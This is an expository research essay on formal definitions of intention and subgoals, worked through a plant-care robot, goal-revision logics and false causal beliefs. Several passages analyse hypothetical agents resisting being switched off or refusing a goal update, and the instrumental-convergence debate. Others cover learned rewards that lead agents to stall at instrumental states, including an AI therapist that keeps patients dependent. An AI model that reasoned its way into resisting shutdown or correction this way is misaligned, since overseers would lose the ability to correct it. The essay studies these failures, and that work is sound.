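2. There is an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set such that E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with each variable in *Y* fixed, in its listed settings, at the value it would have under π].
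3. Nothing in *Y* or in the lists of settings is superfluous, so no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the second condition.

For the plant-care robot, π is watering, worth 0.75, and the only alternative is not watering. The test is whether a guarantee of one of watering's effects would raise the value of not watering from 0.30 to at least 0.75:

| Guaranteed outcome | Settings in which it is guaranteed | Value of not watering |
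|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.30 |
| Moist soil | thrives anyway | 0.30 |
| Moist soil | needs moist soil | 0.80 |
| Moist soil | dies anyway | 0.30 |
| Healthy plant | needs moist soil | 0.80 |
| Wet floor | all three | 0.30 |

Guaranteeing moist soil in the "needs moist soil" setting raises the value of not watering to 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, which is more than 0.75, so the second condition holds. The third holds too, because the value falls to 0.30 if one removes either the soil or the setting. The robot therefore intentionally causes moist soil in that setting.

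A wet floor is a side effect of watering, not a subgoal, even though the robot knows that watering will cause it. Guaranteeing a wet floor leaves the value of not watering at 0.30. Guaranteeing moist soil as well raises the value to 0.80, but moist soil alone does the same, so the third condition excludes the wet floor as superfluous.

Both the moist soil and the healthy plant satisfy Definition 6, so it does not distinguish subgoals from terminal goals. A second check on the model can distinguish them by holding the plant's health fixed. The state of the soil then makes no difference to the robot's utility, so the robot wants moist soil only for the sake of the plant.

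Definition 6 is also narrower than the everyday idea of having a subgoal. If the robot's plant would have thrived anyway, or dies anyway, the robot does not intentionally cause moist soil under this definition, even though it poured the water for the same reason as before. In Hobbs and Gordon's terms, the robot was trying in all three settings but succeeds only in the one where Definition 6 applies. The robot can't tell the settings apart when it acts, so it seems best to list moist soil as a subgoal if the robot intentionally causes it in at least one setting it considers possible.

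This reading also avoids an odd effect of the third condition. Suppose that ferns make up 3 of the 50 percentage points of plants that need moist soil. Guaranteeing moist soil for the other 47 points raises the value of not watering to 0.77, which already beats the 0.75 for watering because watering lowers the robot's utility. The ferns are therefore superfluous. By Definition 6, a robot that waters a fern and saves its life has not intentionally moistened its soil, though it would have if the model did not list ferns separately. Listing them separately changes neither the number of plants that need water nor the robot's reason for watering.

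Now suppose the robot becomes convinced that its plant does equally well in dry soil, but waters it anyway. Watering is still worth 0.75 and not watering is now worth 0.80, so not watering is better even without any guarantee. *Y* therefore needs no variables, and the robot intentionally causes nothing by watering. The definition gives the right result for the changed belief, but it doesn't explain why an agent would act against its own expectations.

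### Coffee, and Louis's uncle

A plan with several steps has several intended outcomes. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. It must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee has a utility of 1 and each step subtracts 0.10, so the plan has a utility of 0.70. If beans were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step and expect a utility of 0.80, so having beans is an intended outcome. The same calculation applies to operating the machine and to staying switched on.

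Staying switched on is a subgoal here only because the robot believes that someone may switch it off and that it can prevent this. If the robot were certain that nobody would touch the switch, a guarantee of staying on would make no difference. Its terminal goal could be the same in both cases, and only its causal beliefs would determine whether it has a reason to resist being switched off.

The definition has to use the agent's own model, as the case of Louis shows. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs him over. He thinks the pedestrian is a stranger, so he would gain nothing from a guarantee of the pedestrian's death, and he does not intentionally cause it. An observer who applied the definition to the objective model could conclude that Louis ran his uncle over on purpose.

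Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They call an action intended only if the agent had an alternative and expected at least as much utility from the action as from every alternative. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, so he would have preferred not to hit anyone. Running over the pedestrian was therefore not an intended action.

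An agent that causes harm because of a false belief may not have intended the harm, but it can still be to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow judgements of blame to use the probabilities that the agent *should* have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that he honestly believes is harmless, because he was too lazy to read the warnings about patients with heart conditions. If a patient with a heart condition dies from the drug, the doctor did not intend the death, but his ignorance does little to excuse him.

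### Intended outcomes are effects of the decision

Ward and colleagues' Theorem 7 states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an "actual cause" of that outcome in the agent's subjective model. An actual cause is roughly something without which the outcome would not have happened, but the formal definition also covers cases where a backup would have produced the outcome anyway. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Her throw is still an actual cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have shattered without her throw.

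The proof depends on the rule against superfluous settings. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome as the agent's actual policy in some setting, then guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, and the rule excludes that setting from the list. In every setting that remains, the alternative would therefore have led to a different outcome, so the agent's decision made the difference.

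It follows that an agent cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot influence. The recommender algorithm therefore does not intentionally cause the user to watch while asleep, so Definition 6 avoids the first fault that Ward and colleagues found in the earlier definition. It also avoids the second, because an intended outcome no longer has to be the best possible.

The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent's action can be an actual cause of an outcome the agent does not intend. For example, the robot's watering is an actual cause of the wet floor, but the robot does not intend to wet the floor. Now suppose that a neighbour will water the plant whenever the robot does not. If the robot waters, its action is an actual cause of the moist soil, just as Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the broken bottle, even though the soil would have been moist anyway. A robot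 that knew about the neighbour would not water, since it could avoid the 0.05 penalty and still have moist soil.

### A path from the decision to utility

An agent's causal diagram can rule out some outcomes as subgoals without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision, through the outcome, to a utility variable. *Agent Incentives* requires the same path for a control incentive.

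The proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to utility, guaranteeing it may change the outcome but cannot change the agent's utility. In both cases, the third condition of Definition 6 excludes the outcome as superfluous.

In the plant-care robot's diagram, arrows lead from watering to the soil, then to the plant and then to the plant's value. An arrow also leads from watering to the floor, but no arrow leads on from the floor, so the floor cannot be a subgoal. The kind of plant affects utility, but no arrow leads to it from watering, so it cannot be a subgoal either.

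A path shows only that an outcome *could* be a subgoal. For any diagram with a suitable path, Ward and colleagues construct a model in which the agent intends the outcome. Each variable on the path is either high or low and copies the level of the one before it, so the decision determines utility through the outcome. The same diagram may give a different result with other functions or numbers. The plant-care robot has the same diagram whether watering subtracts 0.05 or 0.60 from utility, but it moistens the soil only in the first case.

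An unwelcome side effect can also lie on a path. Suppose that a wet floor lowers the robot's utility by 0.02, so that watering is worth 0.73. An arrow now leads from the floor to utility, and there is a control incentive on the floor, because the robot would gain 0.02 if it could water without wetting the floor. The wet floor is still not an intended outcome. Guaranteeing a wet floor would lower the value of not watering to 0.28, and guaranteeing it along with moist soil would achieve nothing more than guaranteeing moist soil alone. Definition 6 therefore distinguishes subgoals from foreseen harms, while the path and control incentive criteria do not.

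The path test is useful to designers because they can sometimes remove a path. *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Rebecca Gorman and a co-author, retells an example in which an AI system gains utility from clicks and finds that it can get more of them by influencing the user's opinions. These opinions lie on a causal path from what the system shows the user to the user's clicks.

*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method for tasks with many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, because each action can affect them and they all contribute to its total reward. Under MONA, the agent chooses each action only for that step's rewards, one of which reflects approval of the action. No path to those rewards passes through a later state, so the agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not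 on later ones. This removes a reason to set up later rewards, provided the diagram describes the training correctly.

### The choice of variables

Which outcomes an agent intends can depend on how finely its model divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track that loops back to the five, but a man is standing on the loop, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit him but does not intend him to die. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving.

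Two goals on the same causal chain cause a similar problem. In one example, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but leads to good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job, worth another 10. Studying is therefore worth 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the student would also get the job, so not studying would be worth 20, and the grades pass the test for intention on their own. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, which is less than 19, so the job does not pass on its own. The student therefore does not seem to intend to get a job, although the job would have been reason enough to study.

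Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes from good grades. Guaranteeing both that feeling and the job gives a utility of 20, while guaranteeing either alone gives only 10, so the job now counts as intended. Definition 6 has the same problem if a single utility variable covers both benefits. If grades and job each have their own utility variable, the utility of the grades can take the place of the sense of accomplishment, and the job satisfies the definition.

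These examples don't make intention arbitrary, since some models describe an agent's beliefs better than others. But applying the definitions to an AI system requires knowing which events the system distinguishes and which it believes are connected.

### Limits and rival approaches

Checking every combination of variables takes a lot of computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is in general as hard as the problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists regard as intractable. They expect practical cases to be easier, because usually only a few outcomes affect an agent's utility. If no relevant set contains more than *k* variables, the computation grows only as a polynomial of degree *k*. Definition 6 also requires searching over lists of settings.

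Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision. This covers an agent that chooses a policy at the start and then follows it, but not one that makes several decisions and may change its mind between them. For agents that act over time, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead uses an "intention quotient". An agent shows commitment to a goal if its quotient stays high until the agent believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. The paper also reports that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and that researchers have not agreed on any such definition.

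When there are several agents, fixing an outcome may also change what the others do. For example, a caretaker who hears that moist soil is guaranteed may stop checking the plant. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out that the effect of an intervention depends on whether each agent chooses its policy before or after learning of it. They show how to build any intervention from a basic set that allows for both cases. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) deals with influence diagrams in which agents have beliefs about one another's beliefs. A definition of subgoals for several agents would have to specify who knows about the guarantee and who knows that they know.

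The law sometimes uses a wider notion of intention than Definition 6, which covers only direct intent. Hal Ashton, some of whose requirements for a definition of intent Ward and colleagues adopt, notes that someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Definition 6 would treat the deaths as a side effect. This suits a definition of subgoals, since the bomber would be equally satisfied if everyone survived, but it means that a list of an AI system's subgoals may leave out the worst harms it knowingly causes.

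Side effects are also prominent in logical theories of intention. One recent approach, which *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses, represents an agent's decision problem as a set of mutually exclusive solutions and lets the agent intend only what that problem distinguishes. A robot choosing between moist and dry soil could then intend moist soil but not a wet floor, because the floor is not part of its decision problem. The paper argues that a refined version of this approach still validates too many inferences. For subgoals, the causal test has the advantage of explaining why the floor is irrelevant: wetting it does nothing for the plant.

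The legal theorist R. A. Duff proposed a simpler test, that an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. The plant-care robot would have failed if the soil had stayed dry, but not if the floor had, so the two tests agree here. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes this test and Duff's definition, by which an agent acts with an intention if it wants a result, believes that its action might bring the result about, and acts because of that belief. The paper observes that neither the test nor the definition requires planning. In training, a reinforcement learning agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that led to reward. One could describe this as acting on a belief, though the paper raises the possibility that this stretches the word "belief" too far.

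Definition 6 also requires a causal model, which is needed to work out what an alternative policy would achieve under a guarantee. Ward and colleagues assume that the agent can be understood as using such a model to choose well, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far this holds for language models. They also give a purely behavioural version, which an observer can apply without knowing the agent's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise represents an AI system's beliefs as a causal influence diagram, and calls it controversial to attribute beliefs to such systems.

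*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), a later application, defines intent by an algorithm's design rather than by the agent's beliefs. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This identifies what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the system pursues, as with the robot whose trainer rewards it only for moist soil.

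## What happens to a subgoal when the belief or the goal behind it is given up?

An agent should drop a subgoal when it stops believing that the subgoal helps, or when it achieves the parent goal, gives it up or learns that it is impossible. The plant-care robot needs no special rule for this, because it recalculates the expected value of watering at each decision. But an agent that stores its subgoals between decisions needs a way to remove those that no longer serve a purpose.

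### Goals held for a reason

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built such a rule into *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), a logical theory of what it means to stick to a goal. They define a goal that an agent holds relative to a reason. The agent wants *p* to come about, believes that *p* is not yet true, and will not give up wanting *p* until it believes at least one of the following:

- *p* is now true;
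- *p* will never be true;
- the reason *q* is false.

For the plant-care robot, *p* is moist soil, and *q* could be "I want a healthy plant, and this plant needs moist soil", so the reason can include both the parent goal and the causal belief. Cohen and Levesque use belief rather than knowledge, so *q* may be false from the start. The driver who has not heard that the store is closed can want to reach it because it sells milk, and may turn back when they hear it is closed.

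The definition only specifies how long the agent must keep the goal. A robot that has stopped believing *q* may therefore forget about moist soil, but the clause about *q* doesn't require it to.

### A logic of adopting and dropping

Khan and Lespérance (2009), in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, treat adopting and dropping a goal as actions in their own right. Their agent keeps a list of goals in order of priority, with level 0 at the top. In their example, she wants always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy. She then adopts working hard as a subgoal of being rich, adopts being energetic as a subgoal of working hard, and finally drops working hard:

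| Level | At first | Adopts working hard | Adopts being energetic | Drops working hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rich | rich | rich | rich |
| 1 | PhD | PhD | PhD | PhD |
| 2 | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| 3 | | rich and works hard | rich and works hard | |
| 4 | | | rich, works hard and energetic | |

The agent goes down the list from the top and chooses each goal that is compatible with what she knows and with the goals she has already chosen. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with always being rich and with always being happy, so at first she pursues riches and happiness. The PhD stays on the list in case circumstances change. If she goes bankrupt, always being rich becomes impossible, so she takes up the PhD and stops pursuing happiness.

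The logic always stores a subgoal together with the goal it serves. When the agent adopts working hard for the sake of being rich, she adds a level that contains both. When she drops a goal, she empties every level that implies it. Dropping hard work therefore empties levels 3 and 4 but leaves the goal of being rich at level 0. If she dropped the goal of being rich instead, she would empty levels 0, 3 and 4 and pursue the PhD. Bankruptcy has a similar effect even if she drops nothing, because levels 0, 3 and 4 all require her to be rich and so become impossible.

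A new subgoal goes to the bottom of the list, even if its parent is at the top. Suppose that hard work would make the agent unhappy. If she knows another way to be rich, she sensibly keeps happiness as a goal and doesn't work hard. If hard work is the only way, then being rich already rules out being happy, so she works hard.

Khan and Lespérance prove that dropping a parent goal removes its subgoals, except any that have become inevitable, and that dropping a subgoal leaves its parent in place. They also say that a subgoal should be dropped once its parent is achieved, but their logic does not seem to ensure this. Suppose the plant-care robot wants its plant to be healthy at some point and has adopted the subgoal that the soil be moist at some point. If the plant recovers by itself, the parent goal in the stored pair is achieved but the subgoal is not. One of their results implies that the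 agent keeps an unachieved goal of this kind after any action other than dropping a goal. The robot would therefore keep trying to moisten the soil until it took a separate action to drop the subgoal.

The causal belief matters even less. To adopt a subgoal, the agent must have the parent goal and must not already have the subgoal, but she need not believe that the subgoal helps achieve the parent goal. In their example, Khan and Lespérance say she knows that hard work is one way of being rich, but the logic does not require this. If she learned that hard work does nothing for her wealth, level 3 would not change, because being rich and working hard would still be compatible.

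The theory does not cover false causal beliefs. In its logic, whatever the agent knows must be true, so it cannot describe someone who works hard because they mistakenly believe it will make them rich. Khan and Lespérance think much of their account should extend to belief, but they leave that to future work. Cohen and Levesque's reason *q* can fill this gap if we add a rule that the agent must drop the subgoal when it stops believing *q*.

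The formal definition of a subgoal also needs a small repair. It counts ψ as a subgoal of φ if some level contains φ without ψ, and every level that contains ψ also contains φ. Anything the agent doesn't want appears on no level, so it trivially meets the second condition. If she wants to be rich, the literal definition therefore counts burning down her house as a subgoal of being rich, even though she doesn't want to burn it down. Requiring ψ to appear on at least one level fixes this.

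### Subgoals that damage their parents

Yudkowsky calls it "subgoal stomp" when an agent pursues a subgoal in a way that damages the parent goal. In his example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof, which kills everyone, including the person who asked. He compares this to putting on one's shoes before one's socks.

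In a cleanly causal goal system, a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what, so the system has no reason to pursue a subgoal that defeats its parent. Yudkowsky therefore looks for ways the link to the parent can fail. One is a lack of foresight, where the AI looks only a short way ahead when it plans the proof, or doesn't know enough to see what the conversion would do to people. He thinks a system that can rebuild the solar system should also be able to notice that people live there, and he expects harmless mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.

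The link also fails if the programmers make proving the hypothesis a terminal goal. They want a proof because somebody would like to read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill anyone. If they only instruct the AI to find a proof, its goal includes neither that reason nor that limit. This is the more worrying of the two failures because more intelligence would not help an AI that is not mistaken about its own goal.

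A stored subgoal can also go out of date. When an agent's beliefs change, it takes time to update everything that depends on them, and meanwhile the agent may act on a subgoal it no longer has reason to pursue. Yudkowsky proposes that the agent check the path from the terminal goal to the subgoal before acting.

Habits are harder to catch, because an agent may follow one without consulting its goals. Suppose a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, then asks at 7:13 one evening. If the AI has formed the habit of starting its answer with "six", it might reply "six-thirteen". Yudkowsky points out that the AI itself would consider this an error and would try to prevent such habits if it could foresee them.

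He also considers an agent that has achieved its only terminal goal, which nothing can later undo. Every action is then equally worthless to it. The agent might become inactive or act at random, but it might also keep working steadily towards a subgoal that it had failed to cancel, even though it no longer had any reason to pursue it.

### Rewards that treat a means as an end

An AI system that learns from people's choices what they want can mistake a person's subgoal for a terminal goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. If Alice ate vegetables only for her health and then learned that they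 did nothing for it, an assistant that had recorded them as something she enjoys would keep serving them.

One might expect such a mistake to be fairly harmless, since an agent that gets credit for useful intermediate steps would at least work through the task as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show that this can be badly wrong, using an environment with three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do there |
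|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | stay, or try to move on, which works with probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | *M* | return to the common state |

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. If ε is 1/15 and *M* is 20, the agent takes an average of 15 steps to leave the common state, then spends one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. The cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

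The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high *value*, meaning that an agent there can expect good rewards soon. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward "conflates" reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

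where β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. Adding a constant or changing the scale makes no difference. The figures above give these results:

| β | Learned reward at instrumental goal | Learned reward at terminal goal | Average for the cycle | Average for staying at instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 |

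At 10%, the agent still behaves well. At 15%, it gets more learned reward by staying at the instrumental goal, so its average true reward falls from 1.12 to −1. The agent switches at about 12.6%. The learned reward at the terminal goal has hardly changed, but the agent can collect it only once every 17 steps, while it can collect the small reward at the instrumental goal at every step.

A rarer and larger true reward makes the agent more sensitive to conflation. If *M* is 1,000 and ε is 1/10,000, a conflation of about 0.11% is enough. The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises a learned reward with at least that degree will end up with −1 if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

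The other two theorems concern how the conflation arises. A common method of learning rewards shows people two short stretches of behaviour and asks which they prefer. It assumes that they compare the rewards within each stretch, but they may also consider where each stretch ends and prefer one that leaves the agent well placed. If they do, and the method has unlimited comparisons between single steps that start from the same state and together link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state environment, the agent then earns −1 whenever *M* is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε at 1/15, this happens for any *M* above about 1.08.

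These proofs apply to one very small environment, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect trouble in other environments where an agent can only rarely reach the best states but can easily return to a useful but unrewarding one. They find this pattern in a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high for being on the way to the key. This supports the mechanism, but one game is not enough evidence to tell how common it is.

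They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist the urge to wash their hands for one minute, and then for longer and longer. If the AI learned that one-minute successes are good in themselves, it might ask for them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming and the AI would lose the reward.

Designers can reward progress safely if they reward changes in value instead of the state itself. In a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, an agent earns a reward for climbing the ladder, loses the same amount for climbing down, and earns nothing for standing on the top rung. A learned reward doesn't guarantee this safety if nobody knows which part of it reflects value.

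In this failure, the trained agent never had the subgoal, although it looks as if the agent kept the subgoal after it stopped serving its purpose. The plant-care robot didn't have the subgoal either when its trainer rewarded it only for moist soil.

### Keeping one's present goals

Agents may have reason to protect the goals they already have. Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis", which *Instrumental succession* quotes, holds that some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Keeping one's current goals is usually counted as one of these things. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will not choose an action it can predict would alter that function, because afterwards it would no longer maximise what it cares about now.

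Suppose the plant-care robot will look after a plant in each of the next ten weeks, and its owner offers an update that would make it care about clean windows instead. Judged by the robot's present goal, keeping that goal is worth 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, while accepting the update is worth 10 × 0.30 = 3, because the robot would stop watering. Refusing the update is therefore a subgoal of having healthy plants.

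Like any other subgoal, keeping one's present goals depends on a causal belief. If the robot believed that its owner would take over the watering, the updated future would be worth 10 × 0.80 = 8, and the robot would accept the update. It would also have no reason to refuse if it didn't realise that the update would change its goal. Yudkowsky adds that an agent whose goal can be achieved once and for all loses its reason to go on existing when it achieves that goal, and that an agent whose goal is to end its own existence never has that reason. He lists keeping one's present goals among the subgoals that designers should avoid, since it would stop an AI from improving on the goals its programmers gave it.

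Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. He finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are picked at random. This supports Bostrom on this point, although a bias is weaker than a rule every agent would follow.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They point out that the convergence thesis relies only on agents taking suitable means to their ends, not on their choosing those ends for good reasons. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She ate any cake she was offered while she had the goal, and she no longer had it when she refused the slice. Southan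 and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replies to the paper by adapting its example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and is refusing a necessary means to it.

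Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that it would normally be irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's goal, but say "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself". By the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in refusing the necessary means, whether or not one still has the goal when the failure comes. The critic's answer is stronger, because if Marian had poured away her paint on the first day, doing so would already have been a mistake that day.

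Other commenters thought that the argument applied only to short-sighted agents, which do not look beyond the next step. Rhys Southan replied that it does not depend on short-sightedness. He added that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it normally makes an agent more likely to achieve that goal. He said the paper claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and doesn't predict that AI systems will do so. Southan also accepted that an AI might protect its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence.

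Whether an agent resists a change of goal depends largely on which goal it uses to judge the future. One commenter compared agents that score every later moment by their present goal with agents that score each moment by whatever goal they will have then. The plant-care robot uses its present goal, so it refuses the update. If it used its future goals instead, it could adopt a goal that is always satisfied, score 1 every week, and expect 10 instead of 7.5, so it would want to change its goal. The commenter doubted that anyone had found a satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to such changes, and thought that present AI systems care about some things in a way that leads them to resist change.

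We can therefore settle whether goal preservation is a subgoal without deciding whether Marian is irrational. If an agent chooses actions by their expected value under its present goals, and believes that losing a goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved, then keeping the goal has value for the agent. Khan and Lespérance's agent is different because she can drop any goal at any time, and nothing in their logic counts against doing so.

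The dispute arises only for this subgoal because the means and the parent goal are the same thing. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall, she also loses her reason for keeping that want, so she has no reason for regret afterwards. But she does have a reason to press the button beforehand, when she has to choose.

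## What does a false causal belief do to a plan?

A plan that rests on a false causal belief may waste effort, defeat its own goal, or leave out a step that would have helped. It may also work well. The plant-care robot thinks half of all plants need moist soil. If the true share were 20%, the robot would be wrong, but watering would still be its best choice, because it gains by watering whenever the share is above 5%.

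### Six kinds of error

The result depends on what the agent's model gets wrong. These examples are invented:

| Error | What the robot believes | What is true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link that does not exist | Music makes plants healthy | Music does nothing for plants | Wasted effort |
| A reversed link | Shiny leaves make plants healthy | Health makes leaves shiny | Wasted effort |
| A common cause taken for a cause | Faded curtains make plants healthy | Sunlight fades curtains and helps plants | Wasted effort |
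| A link with the wrong sign | Moist soil helps this plant | Moist soil rots its roots | Self-defeating plan |
| An omitted side path | Watering only moistens the soil | Watering also spreads mould | Depends on the mould |
| A missed link | Moist soil makes no difference | The plant needs moist soil | Useful subgoal never adopted |

A robot that plays music, polishes leaves or bleaches curtains to improve its plant's health wastes time and resources, because none of these actions makes the plant healthier. Music may not even be correlated with plant health, but shiny leaves and faded curtains are. The robot could use them to predict which plants are healthy, but changing them does not help the plant, just as washing yellow stains off a smoker's fingers does not prevent cancer.

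The reversed link and the common cause also keep an agent from seeing useful actions. A robot that credits the curtains for its plant's health may never think of moving the plant into the sun. If its owner wanted shiny leaves for a photograph, a robot that believed shiny leaves cause health would not see that it could produce them by keeping the plant healthy.

An agent works against its own goal when it acts on a belief that gets the direction of an effect backwards. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but the Dexters believe driving on the right is safer and the Sinisters believe driving on the left is. If driving on the right is safer, a Sinister victory would cause more accidents because the Sinisters' causal belief is false, even though nothing is wrong with their goal.

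An omitted side path may or may not ruin a plan. Suppose that moist soil helps exactly as the robot believes, but its watering also spreads mould, which kills a share *m* of the plants that would otherwise be healthy. Watering is then worth 0.80 × (1 − *m*) − 0.05, and leaving the plant alone is still worth 0.30:

| Plants killed by mould (*m*) | Healthy if watered | Value of watering |
|---|---|---|
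| 25% | 60% | 0.55 |
| 60% | 32% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 20% | 0.15 |

At 25%, the robot has overlooked something real but should still water. At 60%, watering raises the plant's chances slightly, from 30% to 32%, but this gain is smaller than the 0.05 that watering subtracts. At 75%, watering lowers the plant's chances, which defeats the plan's purpose.

### The robot in three worlds

Now keep the robot's beliefs as they were at the start and change only the world. The robot always expects 0.75 from watering and 0.30 from doing nothing, so it always waters:

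| What moist soil really does | Healthy if watered | Value of watering | Value of not watering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as believed | 80% | 0.75 | 0.30 | the plan works |
| Nothing | 30% | 0.25 | 0.30 | wasted effort |
| Rots the roots | 10% | 0.05 | 0.30 | self-defeating plan |

Moist soil is a subgoal in all three worlds, because the robot's reasons are the same in each. In the world where moisture does nothing, 30% of the watered plants are healthy at the end of the week. In Hobbs and Gordon's terms, the robot tried and lucked out with those plants, but it did not succeed with any plant in that world.

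The robot's forecast is too high by 0.50 in the second world and 0.70 in the third. Acting on the forecast gives a worse result than leaving the plant alone, but only by 0.05 in the second world and 0.25 in the third. An agent can badly mispredict the outcome and still choose an action nearly as good as the best one.

A missed link loses more here than either of these errors. If moist soil helps but the robot thinks it makes no difference, the robot leaves the plant alone and gets 0.30 instead of 0.75, a loss of 0.45. The missed link ranks worst because watering subtracts only 0.05 and does a lot of good. If watering subtracted 0.40, watering needlessly would lose 0.40 and a missed link would lose only 0.10.

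### When the damage looks like a reason to continue

A self-defeating plan is worse if the agent repeats it, and worse again if the damage prompts the repetition. Suppose the robot believes that yellow leaves mean thirst, and waters whenever it sees them. This plant's leaves turn yellow because its roots are rotting. To put invented numbers on it, the leaves are yellow whenever fewer than 90% of the roots are healthy, each watering kills a fifth of the remaining healthy roots, and a week without water restores half of what the plant has lost. The plant starts with 88% of its roots healthy:

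| | Robot waters when leaves are yellow | Robot leaves the plant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| After week 1 | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| After week 2 | 56.3% | 97.0% |
| After week 3 | 45.1% | 98.5% |

Each watering keeps the leaves yellow, so the robot waters again. If it had skipped a single watering, the leaves would have turned green and it would have had no reason to water the following week. The same thing would happen to a dieter whose strict diet caused the overeating it was meant to stop.

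The rule works for a thirsty plant because water turns its leaves green, and the robot then stops watering. Whether the rule corrects a problem or makes it worse depends on the sign of one causal link, the effect of water on leaf color.

### Sound subgoals that undo one another

A plan can also fail even when every subgoal in it serves the parent goal. The standard example from planning research is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B sit on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, so a simple planner takes "A on B" and "B on C" as subgoals and handles them one at a time.

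If the planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, so it has to take the pile apart to free A. In either order, it has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second. The solution is to mix the steps for the two subgoals by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

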